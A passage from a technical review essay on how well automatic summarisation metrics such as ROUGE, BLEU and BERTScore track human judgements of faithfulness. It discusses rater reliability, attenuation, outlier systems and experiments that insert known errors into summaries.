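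The experts' ratings also had a weakness, because their scores for coherence and relevance overlapped heavily. SummEval defines these as different qualities: coherence is how well the sentences build on one another, and relevance is how well the summary selects the important content. Yet when the same expert rated both, the Kendall correlations were between 0.65 and 0.71, almost as high as those between different experts' ratings of coherence (0.69 to 0.81). In the factor analysis, the two underlying qualities correlated at 0.86. Xiao and colleagues suspect a problem in the rating process. But one expert's relevance ratings also correlated at 0.74 with another expert's coherence ratings, so the overlap does not come only from individuals giving a summary similar marks on every quality. The better systems may simply have been better at both. Faithfulness was more distinct, with correlations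 of 0.51 to 0.68 with the other three qualities.

A metric's name was a poor guide to what it measured. The version of G-Eval that asks GPT-4 about coherence correlated more strongly with the experts' ratings of fluency and relevance (0.75 for both) than with their ratings of coherence (0.65). SummaQA, which tests whether a program can fill in names missing from the source by reading the summary, responded only to faithfulness. Xiao and colleagues consider this an advantage over a G-Eval score with a slightly higher correlation, because a change in SummaQA is easier to interpret.

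### How noise lowers a correlation

Random error in either measurement makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect, called attenuation, in the early twentieth century:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_X \times \text{reliability}_Y}$$

Suppose a metric's true correlation with faithfulness is 0.8, the metric's reliability is 0.9 and the raters' is 0.5. The expected correlation in the data is 0.8 × √0.45, or 0.54. A reader who sees only 0.54 might blame the metric, although the drop from 0.8 is mostly due to the raters' low reliability.

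By the same formula, if the raters' reliability is 0.5, even a flawless metric cannot be expected to correlate with their ratings above √0.5, or 0.71. Almost every metric would then fail Reiter's rule of thumb, which is a correlation of at least 0.7 and ideally 0.85. A flawless metric could reach 0.85 only if the raters' reliability were at least 0.72, which is presumably why Reiter's rule specifies high-quality human evaluation.

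Noise does not fully explain every weak correlation, though. With the same raters and a perfectly reliable metric, an observed correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a true one of only 0.28. The correction also assumes that the errors are random and unrelated. If both the raters and the metric give long summaries higher scores than they deserve, this shared bias inflates the observed correlation, and correcting for noise inflates it further.

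Reliability depends on the texts as well as the raters. If the variance of the raters' errors is 0.25 and the true quality of the summaries has a variance of 0.75, the ratings have a reliability of 0.75. If the same raters, with the same error variance, rate uniformly good summaries whose true quality has a variance of only 0.25, reliability drops to 0.5. Correlations between a metric and human ratings therefore tend to fall as systems improve, even if neither the metric nor the raters have become worse.

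### How far raters agree

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had two groups of people rate the same summaries on the four qualities. For each summary they used five crowd workers, whom they recruited online and selected for a record of approved work, and three experts who had written papers or a thesis on summarisation. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, a different coefficient from Cronbach's:

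$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement observed among ratings of the same summary, and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff recommended treating data with an alpha below 0.8 as unreliable.

Agreement was 0.49 among the crowd workers and, at first, only 0.41 among the experts. The experts then rechecked ratings that differed from a colleague's by more than two points, and their agreement rose to 0.71. They could see one another's scores during the recheck, so the 0.71 partly reflects experts moving towards their colleagues' ratings and is not the level three new experts would reach independently.

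The correlation between the experts' and the crowd workers' average ratings was close to zero. One summary of a news story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped contained the sentence "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for faithfulness and the crowd workers gave it 3.4. Another summary was accurate but repeated itself ("camera camera camera"). The experts gave it 5.0 for faithfulness and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers' overall impression influenced all four of their ratings.

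Noise alone cannot explain this result. Averaging over several raters cancels part of the random error, and if one treats Krippendorff's α as the reliability of a single rater, the average of k raters has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

This gives a reliability of 0.83 for the five crowd workers and, with the lower first-round figure, 0.68 for the three experts. If the two groups' judgements had a true correlation of 0.5, the observed correlation should have been about 0.38. The crowd workers agreed with each other moderately well, but on something other than what the experts were rating. Anyone who validated a metric against the crowd ratings alone would have used the wrong standard, even though the ratings were reliable enough to use.

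In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, the study that recommended treating length as a separate aspect of quality, Liu and colleagues tried to raise agreement by giving raters an easier question. They split each reference summary into single-fact statements, such as "Didier Drogba replaced Oscar" in a football report. Crowd workers then decided whether each fact appeared in a system's summary, and the score was the share of facts present. The resulting collection, RoSE, has about 22,000 rated summaries from 28 systems. Agreement (Krippendorff's α) was about 0.75. When workers from the same pool rated whole summaries from 1 to 5, it was between 0.22 and 0.35, depending on the question.

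Crowd workers can be fairly reliable raters when the questions are narrow. But in RoSE, their ratings measure how completely a summary covers the reference. If a summary added that Oscar had broken a leg, it would still contain every fact from the reference, so its score would not change. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* warns that high agreement does not guarantee correctness.

Researchers report agreement so often because validity is hard to test. Steen explains in *Holistic Evaluation of Text Summarization*, a doctoral thesis at Heidelberg, that researchers run a human study to find out a system's true quality, so they usually have nothing to check the ratings against. They can judge whether the questions and design make sense, and beyond that they use reliability as a proxy. Unreliable ratings are a sign of an invalid measurement, but reliable ratings may still measure the wrong thing.

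Steen also argues that agreement on single summaries is often the wrong kind of reliability to ask for. In an experiment by Steen and Katja Markert, 60 people rated the coherence of summaries of 100 articles on a seven-point scale. Each article had five summaries, four by systems and one by a person, and three people rated each summary. Krippendorff's α was only 0.22. Steen then split the data at random into halves that shared neither raters nor articles, and correlated the average scores of the five summary sources in one half with those in the other. Across 1,000 such splits, the mean correlation, called split-half reliability, was 0.96. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) uses both measures for ratings of faithfulness, with α for single summaries and split-half reliability for rankings of systems.

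This parallels the difference between summary-level and system-level correlations. Ratings too noisy to judge one accident report can still rank systems reliably. However, the 0.96 is partly due to the spread of the five averages, from 3.5 to 5.3, which made the systems easy to rank. Systems of similar quality are much harder to tell apart. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* estimates that a human study with 100 articles has only about a 20% chance of detecting a difference between two systems whose ROUGE-1 recall differs by one to two points, rising to about 50% with 500 articles.

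### Overall quality is not faithfulness

Someone who rates a summary's overall quality combines several judgements with weights that nobody has specified. A rater may give 4 out of 5 to a clear, well-organised page with one wrong figure, which would be sensible for many purposes but might be dangerous for an accident summary. Researchers have rarely asked raters about faithfulness separately. Steen surveyed 95 human evaluations in summarisation papers from 2017 to 2019. Of these, 65 asked about content, such as coverage or informativeness, 23 about overall quality, and only eight about faithfulness.

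A metric's correlation with overall quality puts only loose limits on its correlation with faithfulness. If the metric correlates with overall ratings at 0.6, and overall ratings correlate with faithfulness at 0.6, the correlation between the metric and faithfulness could be anything from −0.28 to 1.

Asking raters to consult the source does not necessarily solve the problem. In one RoSE experiment, crowd workers rated summaries from 12 systems by personal preference, without seeing the articles. Others from the same pool saw the articles and judged whether the summaries covered the important information. The two sets of system averages correlated at 0.93, and the ratings made with the article correlated at 0.88 with summary length. Among four workers who did both tasks, a person's ratings with the article were closer to that person's own general preferences (0.40) than to other people's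 ratings of the same summaries (0.19). Those two figures are rough because the four rated only about 20 examples. Still, many workers seem to have rated summaries by preference even when asked to judge coverage.

A metric can look good or bad depending on which question the raters answered. On these 12 systems, ROUGE-1 had a Kendall correlation of 0.84 with ratings of similarity to the reference, but −0.21 with the ratings that workers made with the article in front of them. Neither set of ratings came from a question about faithfulness.

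Raters tend to agree on faithfulness better than on most other qualities, probably because they can check a statement against the source. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports an α of 0.80 for faithfulness among the SummEval experts, compared with 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance. For summaries of meetings, *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) reports agreement of 0.84 on factual accuracy and 0.68 on how well a summary suits the reader's knowledge. Faithfulness was also among the most agreed-upon qualities in *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), where raters could check claims against product data. Their overall agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86 in a second round of rating.

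SummEval is not an ideal test of metrics for faithfulness, despite high agreement among its experts, because most of its summaries were faithful. The rating thresholds that Xiao and colleagues estimated imply that each expert gave 86% to 89% of the summaries the top mark for faithfulness. Most systems averaged above 4.6 out of 5, and only two averaged below 4. A metric can therefore get a respectable system-level correlation with faithfulness largely by giving low scores to a few weak systems.

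### How reliable the overlap scores are

Overlap scores have reliability problems too, starting with the software that computes them. Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023), a systematic review of more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE, found that authors routinely omitted settings needed to reproduce their scores, and that many had used nonstandard packages with defects that produce incorrect scores. These defects may do limited harm within one paper, since a defect that affects all systems alike can leave their ranking intact, but they make comparisons between papers less safe.

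ROUGE scores depend on the reference summary even when the software is correct. *References Matter* (2025) uses three collections in which several people summarised each document. It scored each person's summary against the other people's and found an average ROUGE-L of only 0.25 to 0.29. In SummEval, the choice of human author affected ROUGE-1 more than the choice of system did. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring human summaries of the same article differed by about 35 points on the 100-point scale, on average, while the system summaries differed by less than 20.

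They then simulated the usual practice of using one reference per document. They picked a reference at random for each document, ranked the systems by each metric, and repeated this 100 times. The figures are average Kendall correlations between pairs of rankings, which measure how well the rankings agreed. Besides the vector-based BERTScore, the table includes BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings.

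| Metric | SummEval (news, 20 systems) | GUMSum (12 genres, 4 systems) | DUC 2004 (very short news summaries, 4 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A Kendall value of 0.62 means that two equally legitimate sets of references put about 81% of system pairs in the same order under ROUGE-L. For BLEU on the same data the figure is 69%, and chance would give 50%. The near-perfect figures for DUC 2004 may result from its 75-character limit, which leaves writers little room to differ. The GUMSum figures cover only four systems, so they are much less certain than those for SummEval, but they are a reason not to assume that a vector-based metric is always more stable. Adding references makes scores more stable. On SummEval, ROUGE needed between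 five and ten references per article to be as stable as BERTScore was with one, when only the best match was kept. Averaging over the references worked better, so authors also need to report which method they used.

*References Matter* also compares the metrics with human ratings of single summaries. The correlations were weak for the older systems in SummEval. They were lower for GUMSum, where three master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries by four large language models. Adding references did not raise the GUMSum correlations. Attenuation may account for part of the drop, because the models' average faithfulness ratings were all between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5, close to the 4.5 for summaries by people, which left little variation for a metric to track. The genres and raters also differed from SummEval's, so the comparison cannot show how much of the drop came from better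 summaries. Whatever the cause, the scores give an engineer little help in choosing between two competent summaries of the same accident.

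## Correlation studies on general summaries

Most of the evidence on how overlap scores compare with human judgement comes from one type of study. Researchers take N summarisation systems and M documents, have every system summarise every document, and ask people to rate the summaries. They then compute a metric on the same summaries and report how well the two sets of numbers agree, usually as a single coefficient. If x<sub>ij</sub> is the metric's score for system i's summary of document j, and z<sub>ij</sub> is the human rating, the system-level and summary-level correlations are

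$$r_{\text{SYS}} = \operatorname{Corr}_i\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} x_{ij},\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} z_{ij}\right) \qquad r_{\text{SUM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} \operatorname{Corr}_i\left(x_{ij},\, z_{ij}\right)$$

where Corr<sub>i</sub> is a Pearson, Spearman or Kendall coefficient computed across the systems.

Some researchers instead pool all the summaries and compute one coefficient. *CHI* (2026), which proposes a metric for hallucinations, does this for 1,600 summaries of news articles. Its main test, however, correlates the average metric scores and average ratings of the 16 systems that wrote them. A pooled coefficient can be misleading. If some articles are easy both to summarise faithfully and to match, the metric and the ratings will rise together across articles, even if the metric cannot tell a good summary of an article from a bad one.

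A correlation study shows how closely a metric's ranking of particular systems matched the ranking by particular raters. The correlation coefficient can change a great deal depending on the metric's settings, which quality people rated, and the choice of systems.

### News summaries before large language models

Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, tested how ROUGE's settings affect its agreement with human judgement. ROUGE offers eight ways of counting matches. Users also choose whether to reduce words to their stems, whether to drop common words such as "the", whether to report precision, recall or F1, and whether to take the mean or the median of a system's summary scores. That makes 8 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 192 variants. Graham measured how well each variant, and BLEU, correlated with human assessments of the systems in the 2004 Document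 Understanding Conference. Each assessment averaged a coverage score and a linguistic quality score.

BLEU had the highest Pearson correlation, 0.797, and the ROUGE variants ranged from 0.293 to 0.786. Variants of ROUGE-L F1, the kind of score current papers usually report, were between 0.57 and 0.65. The lowest correlation was for a version of ROUGE-4 recall that uses the median, while the same version with the mean reached 0.700. The median version probably did worse because many summaries share no four-word sequence with a reference, so the median is at or near zero for many systems.

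Graham also re-scored 12 systems that researchers had ranked in 2014 using a weaker variant of ROUGE. With the best variant, the system in fourth place moved to first and the one in second place fell to seventh. BLEU's correlation with human ratings also depended on the quality being rated, at 0.94 for coverage alone but only 0.64 for linguistic quality alone. Neither rating measures faithfulness, so the study supports overlap scores as a measure of how much of the reference's content a system reproduces. Even that may not hold for other kinds of text, since Cohan and Goharian (2016) found in *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* that ROUGE was not very reliable for summaries of scientific papers.

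SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries, let researchers examine faithfulness separately. Fabbri and colleagues correlated each metric's average score for each system with the experts' average ratings, using 11 references per article, far more than most researchers have. The table gives Kendall correlations for the overlap scores and for two simple properties of the summaries: their length and their density, which measures how long the passages copied from the source are.

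| Measure | Faithfulness | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Density | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Length | 0.43 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The experts rated 17 sets of summaries, which gives 136 pairs to compare. ROUGE-3 scores matched the experts' order for faithfulness in 85% of these pairs, and ROUGE-L scores in 57%. With so few systems, a metric unrelated to faithfulness would produce a correlation coefficient above 0.35 or below −0.35 about one time in 20. The coefficients for ROUGE-L and BLEU are within that range and so are consistent with no relationship, but ROUGE-3's is outside it. Summary length predicted a system's faithfulness better than ROUGE-L did.

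ROUGE-3 did surprisingly well, since it never compares the summary with the article. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that copying explains this. Most of these systems wrote few new phrases, and those that copied the longest passages were also the most faithful, as the figure for density shows. Copied passages probably also share more three-word sequences with the references. If so, ROUGE-3 scores reflect copying, and the metric could lose its value for systems that paraphrase.

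ROUGE-L ranked two of the systems in the wrong order for faithfulness. The experts gave the least faithful system an average of 3.27 out of 5 for faithfulness, and gave 4.98 to a baseline that copies the first three sentences of each article. Yet the least faithful system had the higher ROUGE-L score, 0.373 against 0.361. ROUGE-3 scored the baseline higher, but only slightly, at 0.099 against 0.093.

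Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, got better results for ROUGE on articles from the same news collection, using a different kind of human score. As in the RoSE collection, the score was the share of the reference's facts that crowd workers found in a summary. Each reference had about ten facts, and four workers scored each summary. The study covered 100 articles and 25 systems, 11 that copied sentences and 14 that wrote new ones.

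In tests by Bhandari and colleagues, ROUGE-2 agreed with the human scores significantly better than any other metric, both for the 14 systems that wrote new sentences and for all 25 systems together. Two other metrics had been best on data from 2008 and 2009. One of them, MoverScore, compares texts as numerical vectors. On the newer data it was almost useless for ranking the systems that copied sentences, with a Pearson correlation of 0.05. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that researchers can easily fit a metric to one dataset. But their human score favours ROUGE, because both measure how much of the reference a summary reproduces, not whether it is faithful.

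The same study found an exception to the rule that metrics rank systems better than they rank single summaries. For summaries made of copied sentences, most metrics did better on single summaries. MoverScore's correlation was 0.05 for systems and 0.74 for single summaries. The averages of these 11 systems may have been too close to rank, while the sentences they selected for each summary still differed a good deal.

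### Outliers and close competitors

A few very bad systems can make a metric look much better than it is. Suppose a metric is unrelated to human ratings across n − 1 systems, and then one more system joins that is worse than the others on both measures by d standard deviations. The Pearson correlation across all n systems is then

$$r = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + n}$$

If a metric's scores are uncorrelated with human scores across ten systems, and an eleventh system falls five standard deviations below their average on both, the correlation across all 11 is 25/36, or 0.69. If the outlier is ten standard deviations below, the correlation is 0.90. In both cases, the metric provides no help in choosing between the other ten systems, the only ones for which anyone would need it.

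Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined the 2019 round of an annual machine translation evaluation in which people had rated translations from 0 to 100. They classified a system as an outlier if its human score was unusually far from the median, then recalculated the correlations between metric scores and human scores without the outliers.

| Metric and language pair | Systems | Pearson, all systems | Pearson, without outliers |
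|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, English to German | 22 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| BLEU, English to Kazakh | 11 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| BLEU, German to Czech | 11 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| BLEU, Lithuanian to English | 11 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| BLEU, Gujarati to English | 11 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| YiSi-2, English to German | 22 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with its source as numerical vectors, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings for English to German, but this came entirely from two outliers. For Gujarati to English, removing the outlier raised BLEU's correlation because BLEU had scored it too high. With outliers removed, BLEU still correlated with human ratings at 0.8 or more for most of the language pairs that had any. These correlations are respectable, and higher than most of those for summaries. A translation has to convey everything in its source, so it usually has less freedom than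 a summary to differ from a reference.

The organisers of the 2019 evaluation had noticed that correlations often fell, sometimes below zero, when they looked only at the best systems. This suggested that metrics fail on high-quality translations. Mathur and colleagues tested that explanation by moving a window of fixed size through the ranking, from the worst systems to the best. With four systems per window, the correlations varied widely. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was perfect for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. Larger windows gave steadier results, with no consistent trend from bad systems to good ones. The correlations are more likely low because the systems in a small group are often too similar to rank, whether they are good or bad.

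Summarisation researchers usually compare systems that are very similar. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) surveyed recent conference papers and found that new systems improved on earlier ones by an average of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on the 100-point scale. They then asked how often ROUGE-1 agrees with people about which of two systems is better when the systems' scores are that close. They used SummEval's relevance ratings and Bhandari and colleagues' scores for reference facts.

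| Data | Kendall, all pairs of systems | Kendall, pairs within 0.5 ROUGE-1 points |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (relevance) | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Bhandari and colleagues (reference facts) | 0.73 | 0.00 |

When two systems differed by the amount researchers typically report, ROUGE was hardly better than chance at picking the better one. Most of its success in the standard design came from pairs of systems 5 or 10 points apart, where the better system is usually obvious. BERTScore had the same problem to a lesser degree. Its correlation on SummEval was 0.77 for all pairs and 0.42 for the closest fifth of pairs.

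But these estimates are uncertain. Only about 24 of the 120 pairs on SummEval are close, so a coefficient of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 ranked about 13 pairs correctly and 11 incorrectly. Even if the pairs were independent, which they are not, the margin of error would be about 0.4 either way. The human ratings may also put two similar systems in the wrong order, which would make a perfect metric appear to fail. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call for more human comparisons of similar systems. They also expect a long series of small gains in ROUGE to reflect some real progress on average.

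Correlations over all pairs are uncertain too. In an earlier paper, *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) estimated how much a coefficient might change with other data. They drew random samples of the systems and articles, with repeats allowed, recomputed the correlation each time and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The ranges were wide for every metric. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, the 2022 paper gives a range from −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 would order slightly fewer than half of the pairs correctly at the lower end and 92% at the upper end.

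Few papers report such ranges, and a range is too narrow if it accounts for variation between articles but not between systems. In a simulation with one metric, Deutsch and colleagues split the systems and articles in half, computed a range from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. Across three collections of human ratings, ranges based on resampling only the articles contained that correlation 58% to 70% of the time, compared with 82% to 98% for ranges based on resampling both articles and systems. A correlation measured on older systems is therefore weaker evidence about a new system than its usual margin of error suggests.

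Computing the metric on more summaries is easy and helps somewhat. In the 2022 paper, Deutsch and colleagues scored each system on all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 that people had rated. This made the metrics' rankings almost constant and narrowed the ranges by an average of 51% on SummEval, but only 16% on the other collection. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human ratings, and collecting more of them is expensive.

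### Summaries by large language models

The systems in these studies were mostly trained on the same news collection that supplied the references, so they learned to imitate the references' style. Large language models follow instructions instead, and they can write a good summary that looks nothing like the reference. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found people substantially preferred summaries by models such as GPT-3, despite much lower ROUGE scores than those of older systems trained for the task. ROUGE gives no credit for new wording, so it lowers the score of nearly every summary that such a model writes. Noise therefore cannot explain the reversal, and testing on more articles would not remove the gap.

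Nguyen and colleagues compared 14 metrics with human ratings in seven collections, from Reddit posts to long government reports. They focused on evaluation without reference summaries, so their overlap scores appear to compare each summary with its source. The table shows Kendall correlations with faithfulness ratings. SummaC, included for comparison, uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another.

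| Collection | ROUGE-L | BLEU | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news) | 0.55 | −0.21 | 0.65 |
| QAGS-CNN/DM (news) | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| QAGS-XSUM (news) | −0.02 | −0.11 | 0.37 |
| TLDR (Reddit posts) | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.31 |
| Arxiv (scientific papers) | 0.39 | −0.61 | 0.70 |
| GovReport (government reports) | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| PatentSumEval (patents) | 0.60 | −0.80 | 0.00 |

They conclude that overlap scores have weak or negative correlations with human judgement. That describes BLEU well, but ROUGE-L's results are mixed. On SummEval, its correlation was 0.55 when summaries were compared with the source and 0.15 when they were compared with references, which fits the idea that overlap with the source rewarded copying. ROUGE's correlations on the patent collection are high, but the collection has only six systems and none of the overlap correlations is statistically significant.

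The rows also mix two levels of comparison. Each QAGS collection contains summaries by just one system, so those coefficients must describe single summaries. The significance levels suggest that the SummEval figures compare system averages. Part of the drop from 0.55 to −0.02 may therefore come from the harder task of scoring single summaries. However, SummaC was also tested on single summaries in QAGS and did better on both collections.

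BLEU's negative correlations may mostly reflect the length of the summaries rather than their wording. The scientific papers are about 28 times as long as their summaries. If the program compared the summaries with these papers and kept BLEU's usual brevity penalty, it multiplied every score by roughly e<sup>−27</sup>. A summary 10% longer than another would then score about 13 times as high because of its length alone. In that case, the −0.61 would mainly show that longer summaries contained more errors.

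The collections are weaker evidence about current models than the paper's conclusions imply. Many of the summaries came from specialised systems that predate ChatGPT, and the patent collection includes just one general instruction-following model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The four large language models in *References Matter* are closer to current ones, and overlap scores correlated only weakly with ratings of their individual summaries.

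Checking exact wording can be useful for patents. One patent defined "RIBS" as "Radio Interface Based Synchronization", and a model's summary turned this into "bribs coordination". A check for words missing from the source would catch this error. Nguyen and colleagues recommend such checks for legal, medical and regulatory documents, where replacing a technical term can change the meaning. They also note that the systems that copied long phrases scored well on ROUGE, although readers found their summaries unclear.

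### Hotel highlights: a good result for word overlap

The strongest recent evidence in favour of overlap scores comes from very short texts. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied hotel highlights, single sentences that a language model writes from a hotel's description and reviews to advertise the hotel. They had no reference highlights and compared each highlight with the hotel's description, which it was supposed to be faithful to.

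They used judgements of 120 highlights from a previous study in which 30 people had looked for invented or contradictory statements. They discarded the judgements of people who missed an obvious error planted as a test, which left 19 to 22 per highlight. They correlated each metric with the percentage of people who had found an invented statement. The table gives Spearman correlations, signed so that a positive value means the metric was a useful guide.

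| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a recent model that judges whether the description implies the highlight | 0.67 |
| Share of words in common | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| BLEU without the brevity penalty | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-L (precision, recall or F1) | 0.38 to 0.56 |
| LaBSE, which compares whole sentences as vectors | 0.12 |
| An older model that judges whether the description implies the highlight | 0.08 |

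Counting shared words gave a correlation of 0.63, second only to one recent model at 0.67, and that gap is too small to mean much with 120 examples. Sentence vectors did badly because a highlight about a hotel always resembles a description of a hotel, so one invented detail hardly changes the similarity. Counting only names of people, places and organisations gave a correlation of 0.05, although a wrong name is one of the worst errors a highlight can contain.

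A highlight that invents an amenity usually contains words that aren't in the hotel's description. If the description never mentions pets and the highlight calls the hotel "pet-friendly", the overlap falls. One extra word lowers the overlap noticeably in a 15-word sentence, but would not in a 200-word summary. Schmidtová and colleagues warn that negation easily confuses word-overlap measures, and the result gives no evidence that the method can detect a missing "not".

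They then collected a second set of judgements, and the correlation fell to 0.17. For this set, 124 crowd workers marked errors in 496 highlights, with two people per highlight. Word overlap correlated at 0.16 with information missing from the description, 0.09 with misleading statements and 0.05 with incorrect ones. The ModernBERT model's correlation fell almost as far, from 0.67 to 0.22, so the data explain much of the drop. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and experts who examined a sample found that slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. The scores were also much coarser, since each error could be marked by only zero, one or two people, whereas the first set used a percentage of about 20 people. The second set therefore neither refutes nor confirms the earlier correlation of 0.63.

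It would be useful to know how word overlap handles incorrect statements in particular, because these most often had serious consequences. The experts estimated how 60 marked passages would affect the business. They judged that 32 were harmless because they contained no real error, 13 would probably not lead to complaints, 13 might, and two could lead to compensation claims or damage the company's reputation.

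Schmidtová and colleagues also had three language models mark the errors in the second set, and concluded that the models were unreliable judges. GPT-4o marked far too many passages, and its reasons often made no sense. In the highlights for longer descriptions, it marked 258 passages, while two groups of human annotators marked 176 and 154. Gemma 3 marked only 85, and o3-mini marked very few, although the ones it marked were accurate. The models marked more errors when asked to be more lenient.

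This is good evidence that these three models disagreed with one another and could not be used unchecked to estimate how common errors are, but weaker evidence that they were worse than people. The two human groups rarely agreed on the location and type of an error, with an F1 of 0.20 for longer descriptions and 0.11 for shorter ones. On the shorter ones, GPT-4o agreed with one human group slightly more than the other human group did, with an F1 of 0.15. Gemma 3 and o3-mini also passed the attention check that most crowd workers failed. Newer models have since replaced all three.

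The study also did not test word overlap and language models on the same task. The researchers used word overlap to score each of 120 highlights and compared each score with about 20 opinions. They asked the language models to find the exact location of each error and compared the results with the noisy second set. *LLM-ReSum* had more success with a simpler task, in which three small language models rated summaries from 1 to 5. Their majority vote correlated at 0.84 with the experts' faithfulness ratings on SummEval, but at only 0.40 on scientific papers.

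### Why ranking systems is easier than vouching for one document

The favourable results share some features. In the hotel study and on SummEval, a faithful text could stay close to its source's wording, and the texts varied widely in how closely they did. Many errors in the highlights were additions, which introduce new words. Large differences between systems also raised the correlations in translation and in the older summarisation studies. Correlations are usually much lower when the texts paraphrase freely or the systems are similar.

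Averaging helps as well, and a simple model shows how much. Suppose a system's summaries have an average faithfulness that varies between systems with variance A. Each human rating equals that average plus a deviation with variance B, and each metric score equals the same average plus a separate deviation, also with variance B. The two deviations are unrelated. The expected correlations are then approximately

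$$r_{\text{single}} = \frac{A}{A + B} \qquad r_{\text{system}} = \frac{A}{A + B/M}$$

where M is the number of documents. If B is nine times A, the correlation for single summaries is 0.10. For system averages over 100 documents it is 0.92, because averaging removes 99% of the variance of the deviations. Yet in this model the metric contains no information about which of a given system's summaries are faithful. Someone could use it to choose the best system with confidence and still have no way to find that system's bad summaries.

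The model also shows why similar systems are hard to rank. If the gaps between the systems' averages shrink to a quarter of their size, A falls to a sixteenth, and the correlation over 100 documents drops from 0.92 to 0.41. More documents would raise it again, but only because the model assumes that the metric's errors are random. If a metric consistently underrates systems that paraphrase, adding documents does not remove the error.

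An engineer with one summary of one accident has no set of scores to average. The correlation of 0.63 for hotel highlights does concern single texts, but even that is modest for this purpose. If the scores and judgements are roughly normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.63 means that, of two random highlights, the one with the higher word-overlap score is the more faithful about 72% of the time. To approve a single text, the engineer would also need a cut-off score and the share of texts above it that contain serious errors. The hotel study reports neither, and they cannot be calculated from a correlation coefficient.

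## Controlled experiments: altered texts and optimised scores

In a correlation study, a metric may seem to measure faithfulness when it measures copying, as ROUGE-3 probably did on SummEval. In an experiment, researchers change one thing and keep the rest fixed. They can insert a known error into a text and see how far its score falls, or they can select or train for higher scores and ask people whether the texts have improved.

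### Inserting known errors

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, altered 500 reference summaries from each of three collections: one-sentence BBC news summaries, longer news summaries, and summaries of written conversations. A program inserted up to one, two or three errors into each summary. One set of errors swapped names or pronouns, for example changing an Irish prime minister to a French one. The other negated verbs and replaced adjectives with their opposites, such as "powerful" drugs with "weak" ones. The researchers then scored each altered summary against its source. The table gives average scores for the BBC summaries on the 100-point scale.

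| Summaries | ROUGE-L, names and pronouns | ROUGE-L, negations and adjectives | ROUGE-2, names and pronouns | ROUGE-2, negations and adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inserted errors | 9.32 | 9.32 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Up to one error | 9.22 | 9.42 | 2.54 | 2.56 |
| Up to two errors | 9.16 | 9.49 | 2.51 | 2.54 |
| Up to three errors | 9.10 | 9.55 | 2.49 | 2.52 |
| Summary of another article | 4.94 | 4.94 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

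ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose as the program added negations and reversed adjectives. ROUGE-2 fell, but only by 0.04 points, which is 2% of the gap between a correct summary and an unrelated one. Gabriel and colleagues report a correlation of −1.00 between ROUGE-2 and the number of these errors. That correlation shows only that three averages lie on a falling line, so it does not mean that anyone could spot a wrong summary from its score.

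The rise in ROUGE-L looks odd but has a simple explanation. Let L be the length of the longest common subsequence and m and n the lengths of the two texts, so that F1 is 2L/(m + n). Now add k words to the summary, and suppose that a share q of them lengthens the common subsequence. The score rises if

$$\frac{2(L+qk)}{m+n+k} > \frac{2L}{m+n}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad q > \frac{F1}{2}$$

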